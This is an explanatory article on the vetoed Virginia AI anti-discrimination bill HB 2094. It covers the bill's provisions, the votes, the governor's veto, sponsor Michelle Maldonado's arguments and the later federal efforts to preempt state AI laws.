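# Michelle Maldonado on the veto of Virginia's AI bill HB 2094 and her plans to bring it back

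## What HB 2094 would have done and why the governor vetoed it

HB 2094, the High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act, was a Virginia bill against discrimination by AI systems that decide, with little or no human involvement, who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. Companies that build or use such systems would have had to check them for discrimination, tell people when a system was making a decision about them and, in some cases, explain a refusal and hear an appeal. Virginia's General Assembly passed the bill in February 2025, and Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on March 24. If he had signed it, Virginia would have become the second state, after Colorado, with a comprehensive law on the subject, according to *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor’s Signature in Virginia* (2025), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale.

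Michelle Lopes Maldonado was the bill's chief patron, Virginia's term for a lead sponsor. She was then a Democrat in the House of Delegates, representing the Manassas area in Northern Virginia, and had previously been a technology lawyer and worked at AOL. She was founding chair of the legislature's Technology and Innovation Caucus and sat on the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which studies technology policy. She has since left the House for the think tank ITIF.

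### Which systems and which companies

The bill covered high-risk AI systems. The enrolled text (the final version, as both chambers passed it) of the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025) defines these as systems "specifically intended" to make a "consequential decision" autonomously or to be a "substantial factor" in one. A consequential decision is one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on a consumer's access to parole or other release, education, employment, financial services, health care, housing, insurance, marital status or legal services. A system is a substantial factor only if its output is the "principal basis" of the decision, meaning that the output is used without human review, oversight, involvement or intervention, or without meaningful consideration by a human.

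That last definition narrows the bill most. A tenant-screening model built to give a leasing agent a score, which she weighs against the rest of the file before she decides, falls outside the bill, however much the score sways her. It is harder to say whether the bill covers a system when an employee clicks "approve" on every recommendation. If the lack of either safeguard is enough, the bill applies, because nobody gave the output meaningful consideration. If both have to be missing, even nominal human involvement might keep the system outside the bill. A court would have had to choose between these readings, with some guidance from a clause that called for reading consumers' protections broadly and exemptions narrowly.

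The bill exempted many systems, including those for narrow procedural tasks or for work preparatory to an assessment. It also exempted nineteen listed technologies. Some of these, such as calculators, spreadsheets and spell-checkers, were surely listed for reassurance. More significant were the exemptions for anti-fraud tools without facial recognition and for chatbots that answer questions or make recommendations under a policy barring discriminatory or unlawful content.

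The bill also exempted large parts of some industries. It treated banks, credit unions and mortgage lenders as compliant if a regulator's guidance or rules on high-risk AI already applied to them. It exempted much of health care, as well as state-supervised insurers covered by existing rules against unfair discrimination. Parole comes first in the bill's list of consequential decisions, but the definition of "person" excluded government bodies, so a parole board using an algorithm would have had no obligations under the bill. The companies with the most reason to worry were probably landlords, private colleges, lenders outside the regulated sector and, subject to a puzzle described below, employers.

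HB 2094 defined a developer as any business operating in Virginia that built or substantially modified a high-risk system and made it available there. It defined a deployer as any business that used such a system to make a consequential decision in the state. A deployer that altered a purchased system enough to create a new material risk of discrimination would also have had to complete the developer's paperwork.

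### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a software firm sells a program that scores job applicants from 0 to 100. A Virginia store chain sets it to reject everyone who scores below 60, with no human review. A woman in Roanoke applies and scores 52.

The bill may not have protected her. It covered "consumers", defined as Virginia residents acting in an individual or household context, and excluded anyone acting in "a commercial or employment context". Read strictly, that exclusion covers job applicants. But the bill's list of consequential decisions includes "access to employment", and the strict reading would leave those words with almost no effect. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, concluded that the bill "ostensibly" covered job applicants, and the discussion below assumes that it did.

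Both companies would then have owed her a reasonable duty of care against known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The bill defined this as use of an AI system that results in *unlawful* differential treatment or impact based on race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. A company that met the bill's specific requirements would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. If it followed a recognized standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), it would also have been presumed to have met the related requirements.

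Before the sale, the software firm would have had to give the chain a statement of the program's intended uses and documents on its limits, its foreseeable risks of discrimination, how the firm had tested for and addressed those risks, and how to use and monitor the program. This information would have needed to be complete enough for the chain to do its own assessment. The firm could have withheld trade secrets, but only if it disclosed that it was doing so and on what basis. After the sale, it would have had 90 days to update the documents following any substantial modification to the program.

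The chain could not use the system until it had a risk management program in place and had completed a written impact assessment. The assessment had to describe the system's purpose, its inputs and outputs, how well it performed and by what measures, its risk of discrimination, and how the company would monitor it in use. A significant update required a new assessment. The chain had to keep the records for at least three years after it last used the system. If it had already done a reasonably similar assessment under another law, it could use that one instead.

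By the time the system interacted with the applicant, the chain would have had to tell her what the system was for, what decision it would feed into, which personal characteristics it measured and how, why those were relevant, and what part humans played. (The enrolled text mistakenly requires the company to disclose that "the deployer", not the consumer, is interacting with an AI system.) The chain would also have had to send her the decision without undue delay.

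Her rights after the rejection depended on where the data came from. If the program had scored only her résumé and her answers to a questionnaire, the chain owed her nothing more. If the rejection drew on personal data she had not supplied directly, such as records bought from a data broker, the chain had to state its principal reasons, how far the system had contributed, and the type and source of the data. It also had to let her correct errors and appeal, with a human reviewing the appeal "if technically reasonable and practicable". Much hiring software works on material that applicants supply themselves, so this condition would have mattered a good deal.

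HB 2094 would have given the attorney general exclusive authority to enforce it. Individuals could not have sued under the bill, but they would have kept their existing claims, such as those under civil rights law. Before suing, the attorney general would have had to determine with the company whether it could fix the violation, and could then have allowed it 45 days to do so. A company would have had a defense if it found its own violation, fixed it within 45 days, reported it with evidence that it had mitigated any harm, and was otherwise in compliance.

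The penalty would have been up to $1,000 per violation, or between $1,000 and $10,000 for a willful one, plus attorney fees and costs. If the chain had failed to notify 200 applicants and a court had counted each as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would have been $200,000, or $2 million if the failure was willful. The penalties would have gone to the state's Literary Fund, which supports public schools, not to the applicants.

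All of this was to start on July 1, 2026, more than sixteen months after passage.

HB 2094 was modeled on Colorado's 2024 law, according to *Victory in Virginia*, a post by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that backed the bill. But Virginia's version was less demanding of businesses. Faegre Drinker's *Virginia Legislature Passes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025) described its language as more industry-friendly and its definition of high-risk systems as narrower. Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Poised to Become Second State to Enact Comprehensive AI Legislation* also called the bill narrower and pointed to its trade-secret protections.

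### The votes

Accounts differ on whether HB 2094 passed with bipartisan support, but the floor votes followed party lines with one exception. FastDemocracy's *High-risk artificial intelligence; definitions, development, deployment, and use, civil penalties* (2025) shows that the House passed the bill 51 to 47 on February 4, 2025, the Senate passed an amended version 21 to 19 on February 19, and the House accepted the Senate's version 52 to 46 the next day. Democrats then held 51 of the 100 House seats and 21 of the 40 Senate seats, according to Schmidt (2025), in *Democrats fail to override Youngkin vetoes in largely symbolic showdown*. The yes votes match those numbers until the last roll call, when the extra vote came from N. Baxter Ennis, a Republican who had voted no on February 4, for reasons the roll call does not give.

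The talk of bipartisanship may come from the committee votes. Open States' *Vote on HB 2094* (2025) shows that the House technology committee split 12 to 10 by party. In the Senate's General Laws and Technology Committee, however, two Republicans, Bryce Reeves and Christie New Craig, voted for the bill, and two Democrats abstained. Open States gives the result as nine to three, with three abstentions. Reeves voted no in the Finance and Appropriations Committee two days later, and both senators voted no on the floor. The bill's history also includes a 39–0 Senate vote, but that vote only dispensed with a reading of the text.

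### The veto

Youngkin gave his reasons in a one-page statement, the Governor of Virginia's *Governor's Veto* (2025). He wrote that he supported "responsible governance" of AI and had already provided for it across the executive branch through Executive Order 30 of 2024, which set safeguards for the state's own use of AI and created a task force of industry experts. He devoted much of the page to the economy, writing that his administration had met its goal of helping to launch 10,000 startups and had added thousands of technology jobs, and that HB 2094 risked "turning back the clock" on that growth just as the AI industry was taking off.

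The governor objected that Virginia already had many laws on "discriminatory practices, privacy, data use, libel, and more". He also argued that a "rigid framework" could not keep up with a fast-moving industry and would most burden "smaller firms and startups that lack large legal compliance departments". He believed government should enable innovators to create and grow. On February 19, the day the Senate voted, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) had urged a veto in a letter that similarly argued for relying on existing laws first.

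Youngkin did not name a specific statute that would achieve what the bill was meant to do, or estimate the bill's cost, so his reasons have to be checked against its text. The text gives some support to his point about small firms. It had no exemption for them, and company size was only one of the factors the attorney general would consider when deciding whether to allow time to fix a violation. His description of the bill as "rigid" is harder to defend, because the bill tied much of compliance to the latest version of outside standards, which change without any action by the legislature.

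Youngkin was right that existing law already forbade the discrimination the bill targeted, because the bill's definition covered only unlawful treatment or impact. But existing law did not necessarily provide the testing, notice and appeal that might reveal such discrimination. Executive Order 30 is the weakest of his reasons, because it governs state agencies, while HB 2094 would have covered private business and excluded government. The two overlap mainly for companies that contract with state agencies, which still have to meet the order's AI standards, as Ogletree Deakins pointed out after the veto.

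*Virginia governor vetoes AI bill*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that Youngkin could have returned HB 2094 with amendments instead of vetoing it. That year he vetoed 157 bills and returned 160 with recommended amendments, according to Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2025). One of the returned bills, HB 1642, barred courts and corrections officials from basing decisions such as pretrial release or parole solely on an AI tool's recommendation. Youngkin proposed clarifying the language about the human decision-maker and removing a provision that left the use of such tools open to legal challenge. For another bill, on blockchain-based organizations, he proposed replacing the new legal framework with a study by JCOTS. He proposed neither amendments nor a study for HB 2094, which suggests that he objected to the framework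 itself rather than to particular clauses.

On the day he vetoed HB 2094, Youngkin signed another of Maldonado's bills, HB 2124, the Synthetic Digital Content Act, which extends the law of defamation, slander and libel to AI-generated content, according to Transparency Coalition's *Virginia Gov. Youngkin signs one AI bill, vetoes another* (2025). Extending established law to AI in this way is consistent with the veto message's reliance on existing law.

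The legislature returned on April 2, 2025, to take up the governor's vetoes and amendments. An override needs two-thirds of the votes in both chambers, and HB 2094 had never won more than 52 of 98 votes in the House, where two-thirds would have been 66. Schmidt reported that House Democrats tried to override 13 vetoes that day and failed each time, while the Senate took up none. The bill's history in VPAP's *HB2094* (2025) ends with the entry "House sustained Governor's veto" and no tally. Such entries normally include a tally when the House holds a recorded vote. For example, LegiPlex (2025) lists a vote of 50 to 46, with 64 needed, for the minimum-wage bill that same day. The House therefore most likely let the veto of HB 2094 stand without a recorded vote.

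## How Maldonado defended the bill against its critics

Maldonado responded to the veto in a short statement, quoted in part in Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025). She was disappointed to lose "our bill on algorithmic fairness", which she said would have ensured that AI "could not be used to discriminate in Virginia". She said such discrimination might be based on "housing, healthcare, education, marital status, and more".

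That overstates what HB 2094 would have done. The bill would have required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination, but it would not have outlawed any discrimination that was still legal. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a consumer privacy group, had criticized the bill for this in February in *Virginia Legislature Passes Weak AI Bill Full of Loopholes* (2025).

Her list is also a little odd, because housing, health care and education are fields in which companies make decisions, not traits, such as race or sex, for which people suffer discrimination. Marital status looks like a trait, but HB 2094 listed it among the covered decisions, along with insurance and legal services. Presumably she meant discrimination *in* these fields. She included health care, although the bill exempted much of it, and left out employment, her main example in interviews. She did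 not respond to Youngkin's reasons in either sentence.

Maldonado also said that "whether it gets signed or not", people in other states were already using the bill as a model, according to Hamid's *Michelle Maldonado*, an interview for the local outlet PW Perspective. Hamid describes the bill as vetoed and the governor's amendments to Maldonado's baby-food bill as still pending, so the article dates from between March 24 and April 2. The quotation sounds as if it came from before Youngkin's decision. Her claim is plausible, but the bill's influence is hard to separate from that of Colorado's law. Pluribus News listed sixteen other states with algorithmic discrimination bills that year and described Colorado's law as the launch point for the whole effort.

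Maldonado argued for the bill mostly before the veto, especially in Pluribus News' *Q&A*, an interview from early in the 2025 session.

### The harms she pointed to

Asked what she was trying to guard against, Maldonado said that "the harms already exist". She said screening software had removed women or people of color from the lists of job candidates that human resources staff received, and that AI in housing lotteries had had "unintended consequences". She named no employer, product or city, so a reader cannot check either example.

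The R Street Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank, came closest to rejecting the bill's premise. It told Youngkin on February 20 that Virginia should not legislate on "speculative future fears" about technologies that nobody had yet developed or widely deployed. That is hard to reconcile with a letter from another opponent of the bill, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had told him a day earlier that 98% of small businesses were using tools that were "in some way AI-enabled". The phrase could include a spam filter, so the figure does not show how many of them use AI to hire workers or choose tenants, but businesses were already using the technology.

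Other opponents acknowledged that bias was real. Adam Kovacevich, the founder of the Chamber of Progress (a technology industry coalition, separate from the U.S. Chamber), wrote that "bias exists both online and offline" in a 2025 Cardinal News op-ed, *Virginia leads the country in tech talent*. His colleague Brianna January argued that it is often hard to tell whether discrimination comes from the data behind a system or from the person who signs off on its decision, according to Andrews in *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it*. That difficulty is, if anything, a reason to test the system.

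A bigger problem for Maldonado is that her bill might not have covered her own examples. It excluded people acting in an "employment context," which WilmerHale read as an exemption for employers. The exclusion was already in the Senate committee's draft of February 12, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2094* (2025). Four days later EPIC (2025) and the Consumer Federation of America asked senators to remove it so that the bill would protect workers, but it stayed in. Even if job applicants did count as consumers, an employer could have argued that the bill didn't apply because its staff reviewed the shortlist, even though nobody had reviewed the applicants left off it. The bill also would not have applied to housing lotteries run by public agencies. Although her examples make a good case for some bill of this kind, they give weaker support to the text that passed.

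### "Both-and"

Youngkin, the U.S. Chamber, R Street and the Chamber of Progress all argued that existing law was enough, or nearly so. Pluribus News asked Maldonado why not hold companies accountable under existing anti-discrimination law, since they had already deployed the technology. She replied that people have "a bad habit of thinking about things in binary terms". She said "I think it's both-and", because she wanted checks before release as well as penalties afterwards.

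This is a fair answer to anyone who presents the two as alternatives. A woman rejected by a program normally sees only her own rejection. She does not see that the program also turned down most of the other women, so she may never think of suing. A check by the company could find the pattern before she applies.

HB 2094 was also "both-and" in its legal structure, because it left existing civil rights claims in place. EPIC wrote that the bill restricted people's rights to sue companies that discriminate against them with a high-risk system, but this is true only in the sense that the bill created no new right to sue. EPIC's stronger objection was that a company could use its paperwork to defend itself against the attorney general.

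In a letter to the House subcommittee on January 27, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) called Maldonado's goal "laudable" but said that nobody had worked out where Virginia law already applied and where it had gaps. In its veto letter, it added that the bill did not fit with the Virginia Human Rights Act, the state's main anti-discrimination statute. Maldonado's "both-and" argument does not answer these objections. She could point to more than a year of talks with interested groups and an endorsement in concept from JCOTS, but a list of the gaps would have been the better reply, and she did not offer one in these interviews.

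Kovacevich was also inconsistent on this point. He urged Virginia to "strengthen existing civil rights laws", which implies that they fall short, but a few lines later he urged it to "just enforce the laws already on the books".

When Pluribus News raised product liability, the Center for Humane Technology's approach, Maldonado said that AI was "too new" for it. Her opponents had the same objection to her bill, so she needed to explain why AI's newness was a reason against lawsuits but not against mandatory assessments. The closest she came was to say that checking a system before release was the right thing to do for humanity.

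Maldonado had answered Youngkin's reliance on his executive order and task force before he vetoed the bill. The Washington Examiner's *Critics of Virginia AI bill claim economy is at risk* (2025) quotes her telling the Virginia Mercury that she wanted requirements in legislation because those "don't expire depending on who's in office". This is a good point, since a later governor can withdraw an executive order.

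### Quality assurance and small firms

Maldonado replied to the charge that HB 2094 would stifle innovation by saying that it required little that was new. Technology companies already do quality assurance, testing products before release, and the bill would have added "a piece to plug into" that process. She described a diagnostic in which a developer notices that some group is missing from a system's output. She said the gap does not prove that anything is wrong, but the developer has to find out why it is there and whether the reason makes sense. She compared this with redlining, the refusal of loans to minority neighborhoods, which she blamed on a failure to check "on the front end" whether a process was fair.

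Maldonado also said that the bill "isn't telling people they can or cannot use" AI. It banned no applications, but the required paperwork had to be completed first. The bill didn't specify the diagnostic she described and left the choice of test to the developer. Consumer Reports wanted the bill to explicitly require testing for disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral rule burdens one group much more than others, and to ban the sale of products whose disparate impact was unjustified.

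The comparison with quality assurance suits a software company much better than a landlord or retailer that buys the software and has no testing department. Maldonado told Pluribus News that "we are focusing first on developers", but the final bill put more obligations on deployers, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Its paper *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*, which compares the bill with the European Union's AI Act, counted two obligations for developers and three for deployers, who are usually smaller and know less about AI. The paper's example was a public school struggling with a fifty-page technical standard, but the bill excluded public bodies, so a small private college would be a better example. Even Adam Cappio of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, thought it might shift too much from developers to deployers,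 though he considered the deployers' duties reasonable in practice.

All this gives some support to Youngkin's and the U.S. Chamber's complaint about small firms. The Chamber noted that Virginia's consumer privacy law has relief for small businesses and HB 2094 had none. Under Colorado's AI law, small businesses that met certain conditions did not need a risk policy, an impact assessment or a website disclosure. Virginia's bill dropped that exemption, as the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon pointed out in *Virginia’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Nears the Finish Line*.

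The bill's text supports this objection more than any other the industry raised, and Maldonado did not answer it in these interviews. The closest she came was an offer, reported by Pluribus News, to keep discussing improvements before the law took effect if Youngkin signed it. A small-business exemption would have been an obvious improvement to discuss.

### The $290 million estimate

In his op-ed, published five days before the veto, Kovacevich wrote that complying with HB 2094 could cost Virginia's "AI stakeholders" $290 million, with further costs at each model update. He cited a Chamber of Progress analysis, which CIO Dive dates to February 2025.

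In National Law Review's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Artificial Intelligence Bill HB 2094* (2025), lawyers at Ogletree Deakins give a much lower figure, "nearly $30 million", which they attribute to unnamed "industry analysts". The Chamber of Progress's figure is $290 million, since its founder used it. The lower figure may be the same estimate with a misplaced decimal point, because $29 million is "nearly $30 million".

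Neither Kovacevich nor CIO Dive explains how the $290 million estimate was calculated. They do not give the number of companies, the assumed price of an assessment, or whether the cost is annual or one-off. They also differ slightly on who would pay. CIO Dive says "AI innovators", while Kovacevich says "stakeholders", which could include any landlord who uses a screening program. Without these details, the estimate is a lobbying figure and deserves little weight.

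The cost estimate may also be too high. It equals 17% of the $1.71 billion at which Kovacevich valued Virginia's whole AI sector, though the comparison is unfair if companies outside the sector would bear much of the cost. He was also wrong that each model update would trigger new costs, because the bill required new paperwork only for substantial or significant changes.

The Virginia Institute for Public Policy (2025), another opponent, estimated that the bill would cost a small business $10,000 to $500,000 a year and a large corporation possibly more than $10 million. The range for small businesses is too wide to be of much use to them. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the $290 million figure, because 29 large corporations at $10 million each would account for all of it.

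Maldonado's quality-assurance argument implies that the extra cost would be small, at least for companies that already test their software, but she offered no figure of her own.

### The lesson of social media

Maldonado cited social media as a reason to act quickly. "We cannot afford to do that [again]," she told Pluribus News, referring to waiting for the damage and then trying to correct course. She made the comparison again the week before the veto on the public radio program 1A, where she seemed to expect Youngkin to reject the bill and said she would try again.

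R Street drew the opposite lesson from the same decades. It credited light regulation of the early internet with making American companies global leaders, and blamed Europe's heavier rules for driving away investment and new businesses. Both accounts can be true, since light regulation could have helped companies succeed while leaving users exposed to harm.

The comparison with social media supports early action in general, but it is a weaker argument for this bill. Discrimination in hiring or lending was already illegal when AI arrived, so Virginians already had some legal protection. Maldonado also did not say which harms of social media she had in mind or which early rule would have prevented them. She had, however, anticipated Youngkin's complaint that a "rigid framework" could not keep up. In the earlier interview, she said guardrails should be "breathable and flexible", though not so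 flexible that they fail to hold anyone accountable.

### Whether the bill was balanced

Consumer advocates thought HB 2094 was too weak. In their February letter, EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America opposed the bill unless the Senate amended it. They wanted an outright ban on discriminatory AI tools, an end to the presumptions that protected compliant companies, and tighter definitions of the systems covered. They also objected that a company could refuse an appeal if it thought one was not in the consumer's "best interest", and that it could withhold trade secrets even from the attorney general.

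EPIC feared that companies would decide the bill did not apply to them. It cited New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. That law's similar definitions give companies discretion, and EPIC said many have used it to avoid complying.

After the veto, EPIC said in *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) that it was "pleased" and offered to help write a better bill the next year. Grace Gedye, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, told Pluribus News that she appreciated the bill's intent, but that many companies could have evaded it and legislators should be "setting their sights higher".

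"Nobody is 100% happy with this bill," Maldonado told Pluribus News early in the session. She said people would always call it too friendly to industry because it had no private right of action. EPIC and the Consumer Federation did ask for this right to sue, but it came last on their list of eight changes. Most of the others concerned whom the bill covered and how easily a company could avoid its requirements, and she did not address those in the interview.

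Maldonado described her task as balancing "competing perspectives that are often diametrically opposed". On February 12 she told a Senate committee that every group that had approached the senators "got something out of this bill" and had also failed to get something it wanted. Readers can check this claim against Shook, Hardy & Bacon's comparison of the bill with Colorado's law as it stood in early 2025.

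| | Colorado's law | HB 2094 | Better for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI output that counts | Assists in a decision and can alter it | Used without human review or without meaningful consideration | Business |
| Impact assessment | At least once a year | Before first use and before a significant update, but with a check of validity and reliability | Mixed |
| Small businesses | Exempt from some duties | No exemption | Consumers |
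| Notice of the decision | If adverse | Always | Consumers |
| Right to appeal | After an adverse decision | Only if that decision used personal data the consumer had not supplied | Business |
| Company finds that its system discriminates | Must tell the attorney general | No such duty | Business |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $20,000, or $50,000 if the victim is elderly | $1,000, or $10,000 if willful | Business |

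Both sides got something, but business got more valuable concessions. The first row matters most, because a consumer gains nothing from a right to notice if the system falls outside the bill. The concessions won over some companies, but not the U.S. Chamber or the governor. Andrews reports that Verizon and the Broadband Association of Virginia told the Senate committee they supported the amended version. CSIS, which had no stake in the bill, judged its duties very light compared with Europe's and its fines extremely weak.

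Maldonado therefore describes the negotiations accurately but makes the result sound better than it was. Opposition from both sides does not settle whether she is right about the bill, because both complaints could be true. Industry said that compliance would be expensive, and consumer groups said that the bill would be easy to avoid. A landlord who rejected tenants on an AI score alone would have had to do all the bill's paperwork, however few apartments she owned. If an employee weighed each score first, she would have had no duties to her applicants under the bill, even if the scores were just as biased.

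## How she read the pressure from industry and Washington

Youngkin vetoed HB 2094 seven weeks before a U.S. House committee took up a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, and almost nine months before President Trump signed an executive order against such laws. Those measures came too late to explain the veto, but they threatened any attempt to bring the bill back. Maldonado, who was still a delegate, spoke against both.

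### The moratorium

On May 13, 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee met to work on budget language that included the 10-year moratorium. Maldonado said the moratorium appeared to be part of a concerted industry effort to kill the momentum of state AI bills, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium*. She said the proposal accounted only for business interests, and that ten years seemed "outsized for the speed at which technology evolves".

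The industry wanted Congress to override state laws. That month Maldonado signed an open letter with seven other Democratic state legislators and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies. The letter, *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, quotes a Politico report that OpenAI, Meta, Google and IBM were urging Washington to pass national rules that would rein in state laws they disliked. Politico also named the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

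The evidence that these companies coordinated, or were involved in the moratorium itself, is weaker. In *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States Off at the Knees*, adapted from the letter, Hester and Marcus (2025) write that the industry "worked behind closed doors on this federal provision", but they cite only the same Politico report. Some members of Congress also had their own reasons to support the moratorium. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told Privacy Daily that he supported the House proposal because a "hodgepodge" of state rules was a "bad outcome".

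The letter's main argument was that Congress would take away the states' power to regulate AI without putting anything in its place. States would no longer have been able to enforce Colorado's AI law or the laws twenty states had passed on deepfakes in election campaigns, even if AI systems were causing measurable harm.

Much of the rest was a reply to Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, who had argued in Lawfare that a patchwork of state laws could hold the United States back in its competition with China. The signers answered that American and Chinese companies were building similar models with the same methods and data, so any lead would be small and brief, and that the cost of regulation was trivial for trillion-dollar companies. They also called the choice between a patchwork and a coherent federal law false, because there was almost no federal law to take the place of state laws.

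That last reply is the strongest, and it has held up: Cardinal News (2026) reported the following spring that nobody had yet introduced a bill for a national AI framework in either house of Congress. The point about trillion-dollar companies is weaker because it doesn't address Youngkin's worry about small firms. The signers also faulted Frazier and Thierer for not estimating the cost of regulation, but gave no estimate themselves. They claimed that the moratorium would undo "literally every bit" of state privacy legislation, although the text they quoted covered only laws regulating AI and automated decision systems.

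The signers based their constitutional argument on the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. But the Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce, and most AI products cross state lines. The signers addressed this in a parenthesis, predicting years of lawsuits. The moratorium on internet taxes that President Clinton signed in 1998 was also a precedent of sorts, and Senator Ted Cruz wanted to model his own planned AI proposal on it.

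### From the summit to the Senate vote

Maldonado raised the Tenth Amendment again on June 3, 2025, at an AI summit in Washington. She called the moratorium "a dangerous path and also reckless and irresponsible" and said states would always need to care about some matters because the federal government was less interested in them (Bloomberg Law, *Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers Oppose Ban on State AI Laws*, 2025). As she had when defending HB 2094, she refused to treat the question as "either/or". She said it was time "for the feds to join us, not to exclude us" (Whitford, *Congress faces opposition from US state lawmakers to moratorium on AI laws*, 2025).

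The other two legislators on her panel were Republicans, and they agreed with her about the moratorium. Giovanni Capriglione of Texas called it "just too big of a hammer to wield". Kirk Cullimore of Utah said that "no regulation is not good for business", which is close to the opposite of Youngkin's veto message. He also predicted that judges would disagree about which state laws the moratorium covered. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, had defended the moratorium as a pause that would give Congress time to write its own framework, but Capriglione objected that Congress was not coming up with a solution at the same time.

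On the same day, Maldonado and about 260 other state legislators sent Congress a letter against the moratorium. The signers came from all 50 states and included 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. They argued that states respond to new problems faster than Congress does, and that Congress had already failed to act on privacy and the harms of social media. The organizers included the Transparency Coalition, which had backed HB 2094.

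This was far more Republican support than Maldonado's bill ever had. But the letter was only about who should make the rules, so a Republican could sign it and still oppose every bill like HB 2094.

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill, but senators were less united than the margin suggests. Rounds, who had supported the idea in May, was among the 99, so the vote rejected that provision but not federal preemption in general, which came back within six months.

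### The executive order

President Trump signed the new executive order on December 11, 2025. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so he relied on lawsuits and funding conditions. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on that list were to lose some of their federal broadband money, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their own grants.

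Colorado's law, the model for HB 2094, is the only state law the order criticizes by description. Trump objected that its ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might lead AI models to give false answers so that no protected group suffers "differential treatment or impact". HB 2094 used nearly the same words, though only for unlawful treatment or impact. If Youngkin had signed it, Virginia would have been an obvious candidate for the list. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that by July 2026 the administration was still citing Colorado's law as a reason to act against the states, even though Colorado had repealed it.

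The broadband money comes from BEAD (Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment), a $42 billion program to connect places without adequate internet service. It is run by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency. Virginia's allocation is about $1.48 billion. The state planned to spend $545 million of it to connect some 85,000 homes and businesses, which left $936 million, according to NTIA's *BEAD Final Proposal Virginia Overview* (2025). The order's BEAD penalty applies only to this leftover, or "non-deployment", money. Cardinal News reported that Virginia's housing department wanted to use part of it to fill gaps in cell phone coverage.

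Virginia's politicians have not always distinguished between the two amounts. Delegate Cliff Hayes, the Chesapeake Democrat who chairs the House technology committee, has given three figures for what was at stake. During the 2026 session he told public radio that it was $300 million, according to WMRA's *Trump order looms as Virginia legislators consider regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). At a hearing on February 23 he said "over $800 million", which matches an earlier state projection in DHCD's *Virginia Broadband Update July 2025* (2025). In May he said $1.48 billion, according to WVTF's *Trump EO impacts new artificial intelligence laws in Virginia* (2026). The second figure is roughly right but slightly out of date. The third includes the $545 million for building connections, which the BEAD clause does not threaten.

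### Whether a child-safety bill was safe

Maldonado doubted that the order was constitutional. She also thought her 2026 bill on chatbots and self-harm was probably safe because it concerned child safety, according to VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026).

Her constitutional doubt is strongest on the broadband clause. Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, pointed out that Congress, which created BEAD, "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI". Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, who helped draft the program, called the threat a "gross overreach of federal power". The clause applies "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", which may be very little. The task force is easier to defend legally because it can only ask a court to strike down a law.

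Her belief about the exception for child safety had weaker support. The exception appears in the part of the order that requires White House advisers to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws, and it bars that draft from overriding state laws that protect children. The clauses on lawsuits and broadband contain no such exception. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) also described the exceptions as limits on the call for legislation. Her belief did have some support outside the text, since the White House said it would not target state laws that protect children, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News.

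On February 12, 2026, the White House sent a one-sentence memo to Cullimore, who had sat beside Maldonado on the panel the previous June and was now the Utah Senate's majority leader. In the memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), the White House said it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican legislator's bill, and called it "unfixable". The bill would have required developers of the most advanced AI models to publish plans for public safety and child protection, and would have protected whistleblowers. The White House gave no legal argument and suggested no changes, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A Utah senator carrying the bill mentioned national security concerns but did not explain them, KUER (2026) reported. By early March the bill had failed, and an advocate for it blamed the memo, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026).

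Maldonado brought up Utah when she spoke to VPM News again in February. She said the Virginia House was weighing "how far do we lean in", given "the potential targeting of Virginia". In committee, she blamed the "chilling effect of the AI executive order on state actions" and said of the states, "We have seen the administration go after them."

The White House's intervention against Utah's HB 286 shows that it would oppose a bill partly about children, even in a Republican state, but it is poor evidence that Maldonado's own bill was in danger. Doug Fiefia, the sponsor of HB 286, had a second bill that session that was much closer to hers. It would have barred companion chatbots from encouraging minors to harm themselves. *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (Cabrera, 2026) reported that this second bill had cleared the Utah House by February 26 and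 that the House speaker said it would "for sure" go ahead. Maldonado may not have known this, since the Utah House was still debating the bill around the time she spoke.

### Other explanations from Richmond

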